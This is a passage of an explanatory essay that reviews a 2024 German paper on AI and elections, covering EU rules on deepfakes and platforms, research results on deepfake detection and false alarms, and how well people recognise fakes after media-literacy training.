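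Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). National authorities enforce the rules. The German government planned to give this role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, and in August 2026 the government referred companies to the agency for guidance. The grace period for older systems to start marking content ended only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how well companies comply.

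### Elections as a high-risk use

The AI Act also sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, whose providers must meet standards for training data and explain how the system works. Bieber and colleagues welcomed that this class includes systems that *can be used* to influence elections, but the law covers only systems *intended* to influence the result of an election or how people vote. It excludes tools that merely help organise a campaign. The paper cites the provision by its draft number, Annex III 8(aa), which is now point 8(b).

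The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A bot sold for persuading undecided voters is therefore high-risk, while a general image generator normally is not, even if some customers use it to forge pictures of candidates. A campaign that turns a general system into a persuasion tool can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties, but an anonymous forger is unlikely to come forward. The high-risk category fits professional campaign technology much better than the fakes that PLS describes.

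Its duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, had postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026. A ban is more useful than a label to politicians and journalists who face blackmail with such pictures, because only viewers would see the label.

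### Online services, advertising and the reach of accounts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers part of what Article 50 leaves out. It applies to online services in general, but only those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections. One of the measures they can choose from is a prominent mark on images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. The European Commission notes that this works for any fake, whether or not it was made with AI, and it can cover uploads by private people.

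Bieber and colleagues suggest that large language models could also fall under the DSA because they supply information. That would help with chatbot errors about elections, but the risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so a chatbot would have to qualify as one of these.

The DSA also requires the largest services to keep public registers of advertisements, showing each ad's content, who is responsible for it, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups and by what criteria. This lets journalists and opponents see messages that microtargeting would otherwise hide from them. The registers' usefulness depends on the quality of their data, and Bieber and colleagues cite a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found shortcomings at every service it examined. Bieber and colleagues call on the authorities to enforce the rules consistently.

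Their most far-reaching proposal is to block or limit accounts that spread political falsehoods on a significant scale. They argue that corrections get lost among the falsehoods, and that by the time a network deletes a post, people may have passed it on in messenger groups. They name the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), Germany's 2017 law on social networks, as a model.

This was a poor choice. Germany had replaced most of that law in May 2024, two months before the paper appeared, when it adapted its rules to the DSA. The proposal also differs from the old law, which made large networks remove individual posts that broke specified criminal laws. The proposal targets whole accounts, often for statements that are false but legal. The DSA does provide for suspending accounts, but for users who frequently post *manifestly illegal* content.

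Bieber and colleagues want legal safeguards for any such interference, whether by the state or by a private network, to protect free speech and prevent governments from censoring opinions they dislike. The DSA provides some of these, since it requires services to give users reasons for a restriction and larger platforms to let them complain. But the paper does not say who would decide that a political statement is false or how many falsehoods would justify a block. If a network wrongly restricted a candidate's account in the last days of a campaign, the candidate might not win a complaint until after the vote.

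## Detecting fakes, and teaching people to check

If the forger's software didn't add a machine-readable mark, or the forger has removed it, someone has to judge the recording itself. PLS expects software to do part of this work and journalists, teachers and the public to do the rest. Software has become much better at detecting fakes, at least in tests, but people working alone do little better than chance.

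### What detection software looks for

Bieber and colleagues list irregular lip movements and blurred transitions between the original and altered parts as traces of forgery in a video. Face-recognition software can expose fakes of well-known people, because a forged face may not quite match the real person's biometric features. Programs can also find small flaws in a synthetic voice, called artefacts, that a live voice doesn't have.

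A newer prototype, which Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert describe in *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (2026), also uses the pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a person's skin, which cameras record even though viewers don't notice it. Their software extracts this signal from faces, compares lip movements with the soundtrack and searches for watermarks.

Detectors of fake voices depend more on how a recording sounds than on the words. Das, El Kheir and Polzehl (2026), in *Abschlussbericht* ("final report"), report that their team measured how much each layer of several large speech models contributed to detecting fakes. The lower layers, which represent features such as pitch and timbre, contributed most. Such a detector can't be used to judge whether a politician would plausibly say something. It also does worse on poor recordings, because compression damages the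 acoustic features it uses.

Bieber and colleagues doubt that detection can ever be reliable. Developers can test a detector only on fakes they already have, and forgers can change their methods until the detector stops working. The paper compares this to the German fable in which the hare races the hedgehog and always loses, and concludes that democracies shouldn't rely on technical defences alone.

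### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

Detectors have another problem, which the 2024 paper doesn't discuss. When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that an online service checks 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine clips. It would flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms would be correct. If the service deleted every flagged clip, it would remove about five genuine clips for every fake.

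The same detector is far more useful to a journalist who has already picked out suspicious clips. If 100 of the journalist's 200 clips are fake, the detector flags 95 fakes and 5 genuine clips, so 95% of its alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore better suited to helping a newsroom than to deleting posts automatically.

### What news-polygraph built and measured

The 2024 paper names four publicly funded research projects on disinformation. One of them, news-polygraph, ran from May 2023 to April 2026 and developed tools for journalists. The *news-polygraph* page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists ten partners, including DFKI. The plan was to test fast checks of daily news with the regional broadcaster RBB and deeper investigations with Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster. DW Innovation, Deutsche Welle's development team, also wanted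 to use paid "crowd workers" for tasks such as working out where a picture was taken.

DFKI supplied four online services that detect synthetic speech, find altered passages in genuine speech, transcribe recordings and check videos for manipulation. The software links the transcript to the suspicious passages, so it can show a journalist which words may be fake. A traffic-light display combines the results of several tools.

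Das and colleagues report their results mostly as equal error rates. A detector gives each clip a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a clip is called fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. In the illustration above, it is 5%. The table shows the rates for four voice detectors, all trained on the same collection of English recordings.

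| Detector | New clips from the training collection | Compressed recordings | Real fakes from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, an older detector | 0.83% | 21.06% | 43.01% |
| TRILLsson-1, built on sound features that ignore the words | 1.39% | 17.17% | 20.08% |
| Large speech model with a small trained add-on | 0.56% | 1.89% | 7.92% |
| Large speech model combined with frequency measurements | 0.40% | 2.71% | 6.03% |

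The detector AASIST was almost perfect on the kind of material it was trained on, but little better than chance on fakes from the internet. Bieber and colleagues describe this weakness. The best of the newer detectors reduced the error to about 6%. Even so, with 100 fakes among 10,000 clips, only about 14% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

The detectors would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The internet fakes date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't include voices from newer generators. Researchers also calculate the equal error rate when they already know which clips are fake, whereas a newsroom has to choose its setting in advance. The report's summary also overstates the benefit of adding frequency measurements. It gives a 38% reduction in error, but in the report's table the average error falls from 7.94% to 6.80%, a reduction of about 14%.

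Some kinds of fake remain much harder to detect:

- When a forger replaced only part of a recording, the error rate was 22.6% on one test collection and 23.8% on another. This matters for politics, where changing one sentence of a real speech may be enough.
- Voice conversion is generally harder to detect than text-to-speech, because it keeps much of the original speaker's sound.
- Detectors make more errors in African and Asian languages than in European ones, mainly because the training data are unbalanced.

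For video, the team analysed picture and sound together and reached error rates of 4.95% on the picture and 2.11% on the sound, using the same collection for training and testing. This was barely better than separate detectors, which had reached 5.12% and 2.14%.

The project gave up on detecting AI-written text as a separate task because human and AI texts are too similar for the method it tried, which was based on the old models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its tools instead check whether a claim can be verified and whether the cited sources support it. This is more useful to a journalist, because knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a text doesn't show whether it is accurate.

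Journalists from both broadcasters tested the services, and their comments led to clearer confidence displays and faster processing. The target for checking audio in a newsroom was under 30 seconds. Das and colleagues write that the pilots met all their goals, but they give no figures on how often the tools were right about the journalists' own material. The laboratory results therefore can't show how many fakes the tools would catch at Deutsche Welle or RBB. The pilots showed that journalists need to know how uncertain a result is, which a plain verdict of real or fake hides.

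In June 2024, DFKI's *Targeting deepfakes* described the aim as "a decisive advantage in the cat-and-mouse game" with generative AI. Two years later, Das and colleagues wrote that detectors need constant adaptation because new ways of generating speech produce new artefacts. Detectors have closed much of the gap, but they still have to keep up with new generation methods.

### The other projects

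The three other projects named in the 2024 paper had different users in mind:

- **NEBULA** set out to detect fake news and explain the results to security agencies and to people who are easier to deceive because of their age, education or language skills.
- **FAKE-ID** was to give police and courts a tool that checks images and videos for false identities in real time.
- **PREVENT** planned a training simulation in which public authorities could watch disinformation spread and test their responses.

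NEBULA comes closest to PLS's own aims, because it wanted detection results to teach people something about the media as well.

Newer projects rely less on examining files alone. Deutsche Welle is working on Fake-O-Meter for AI-assisted verification, PADSE for audio forensics and CleanFeed for transparent journalism. Plaum writes in *CleanFeed* that there is "no single silver bullet" and that media literacy and editorial judgement are among the things needed. After in-house tests, DW Innovation plans to share the results with other broadcasters. ECPMF's *PROVAIDE*, which the research ministry is funding from April 2026 to March 2029, investigates where disinformation comes from and how it spreads. This fits Bieber and colleagues' suspicion that the spread of disinformation matters more than the use of AI.

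Jarvers and colleagues began their MuDDi project by interviewing fifteen German-speaking specialists from public administration, journalism, industry, security agencies and civil society. The specialists rejected tools that only label content "real" or "fake", and wanted probabilities and reasons. They also said that most fakes in their daily work were still "cheap fakes", such as a genuine video with a misleading caption, which has no AI artefacts for a detector to find.

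### How well people recognise fakes

People are bad at recognising deepfakes without help. Jarvers and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Diel and colleagues that put the chance of recognising one at 56%, while guessing would give 50% if half the items were fake. Older people do worse, and foreign-language content and AI-made faces are harder to judge. In an experiment by Cooke and colleagues, knowing more about synthetic media made no significant difference, which suggests that information alone may not protect voters.

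*Gesellschaftliche Auswirkungen systemischer Risiken* (Watolla, Zerrer and colleagues, 2025), a German review of research on disinformation, reports in its summary that around 40% of participants could not identify deepfakes as manipulated, and that many overestimated their ability. The summary attributes this only to "studies", without naming them or describing the clips, so the figure shouldn't be read as an error rate for the German public. It also isn't directly comparable with the 56%, because it is the share of people who failed, not the share of correct judgements.

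Professionals often don't rely on their eyes and ears. *Synthetic disinformation detection among German information elites* (2025) draws on interviews with 41 people in senior positions in politics, business, journalism and public administration. Those in journalism were the most likely to describe checking a suspicious item against outside sources instead of trusting their own knowledge and intuition. The interviews show what people say they do, not whether it works, but checking outside sources has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a flaw in the fake, and it works on cheap fakes too.

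### What PLS teaches

PLS's main offer to the public is its website on AI and democratic society. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *What influence does AI have on democratic society?* (2024), the site explains forgery techniques using graphics and fakes that fact-checkers have exposed. It also has a checklist to help social media users recognise deepfakes and a quiz on telling portraits of real people from AI-made faces. Teachers may reuse the texts if they credit PLS.

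The quiz is probably more useful than the checklist. Jarvers and colleagues report that practising with examples of deepfakes led to measurable learning, while checklists had hardly any effect and general awareness campaigns brought only minimal improvement. Exaggerating typical flaws, as a caricature does, worked particularly well, as did help from AI or a group. But AI-made faces are among the hardest fakes to recognise, and practice with faces from 2024 may not prepare people for later ones. The quiz may help most by showing overconfident users how often they are wrong.

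Heesen took a different approach with pupils from two Berlin schools on 17 March 2023. According to acatech's *Can and should artificial intelligence influence our opinions?* (2023), she first asked whether they had used AI that day, published an opinion online, changed their minds after being on social media or come across fake news. She then explained how AI sorts content and how recommendations reinforce opinions. They then discussed using search engines critically, improving training data and rules for online services. acatech doesn't report what the pupils learned. Still, knowing why a video appeared in their feed will remain useful once fakes no longer contain visible errors in hands and teeth.

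In her May 2024 interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Heesen advised people to check content before sharing it and warned them not to mistake chatbots for search engines. That distinction was already blurred, because the chatbot AlgorithmWatch had tested before the Bavarian and Hessian elections was part of a search engine. A better rule for voters is to confirm dates, voting ages and procedures with the election authorities, whichever tool they used.

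Heesen, Heine and Hüngsberg argue in *KI und Kinder* (2026) that children often lack the mental tools to question complex content. Children tend to regard AI as competent and neutral even when it is wrong, and they may take likes and views as signs that something is true. The paper calls for schools to teach how algorithms select content, why AI makes mistakes, how to judge information and how to notice when a post is playing on their emotions. This would require training teachers and adding AI to existing curricula, which the paper admits will be difficult to do quickly and everywhere.

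Plattform Lernende Systeme also relies on labels, but it overstates the protection the law gives. It writes that the AI Act obliges providers to label artificial media clearly. That duty actually falls on professional users, so a child who watches a private person's deepfake may see no label.

### Does training make people distrust everything?

Counting only the fakes that people catch can make a bad course look good. In another invented example, pupils reject 56 of 100 fake clips and accept 56 of 100 genuine ones before a course. Afterwards, they reject 80 of the fakes but accept only 32 of the genuine clips. They have become more suspicious but no better at telling fake clips from genuine ones, since they still judge 112 of the 200 correctly.

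Jarvers and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which training people to search for an image's earlier appearances did not improve their judgement of genuine content. Watolla and colleagues write that when people know they are seeing a deepfake, for example because it is labelled, this seems to increase their uncertainty and reduce their general trust in the media. According to Jarvers and colleagues, labels can help people tell AI content from human work but don't consistently change how credible they find the content or whether they want to share it.

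None of this proves that all media education breeds distrust, and people do learn from practising with examples, which is a reason to continue. But most of what people see is genuine, so a course that makes them doubt real reports could do more harm than the fakes it teaches them to spot. It would also help politicians who dismiss real recordings as fake. Teachers should therefore include genuine clips in every exercise and count how often pupils reject them.

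The 2024 paper sensibly recommends teaching general media literacy as well as educating people about AI. This includes comparing a claim with other trustworthy sources. Unlike a list of suspicious details, such a comparison can confirm a true report as well as expose a false one.

### Who is responsible for checking?

Bieber and colleagues insist that society must not shift responsibility for democratic opinion-forming onto citizens. Individuals should learn to deal with AI, but society as a whole must keep manipulation out of public debate. The evidence strongly supports this view, since people recognize fakes only slightly better than chance and it would be unreasonable to make voters responsible for a task they perform so poorly.

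Some of the proposals work even if a voter does nothing. These include rules that make online services reduce election risks, the barriers that some companies have built into image generators to prevent pictures of politicians, and newsrooms checking recordings before broadcasting them. But provenance records help only if somebody looks at them, and a notice that a caller is an AI helps only if the listener knows how to interpret it.

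By this test, the paper meets its own condition for public falsehoods, at least in principle, because services and journalists can act on them. It does less well on private ones, such as a call to a voter in a cloned voice or a chatbot's wrong answer about the voting age, because no editor is there to check them. The paper's suggestion that the DSA might cover language models would put some of the burden on companies, but it is legally uncertain, and the final check is still left to the user.

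The education proposals are also vague about who has to act. Bieber and colleagues want targeted support for adult education and political foundations, and say that schools have a duty too, but they name no budget, responsible ministry or way of measuring success. Without these, "strengthening AI skills" can easily mean publishing a checklist and leaving people to use it.

In the paper on children, Heesen and colleagues point out that outside school the responsibility usually lies with parents, who often can't judge the risks. They therefore call for binding standards, possibly with certification, and for clear requirements when companies develop AI systems and institutions buy them.
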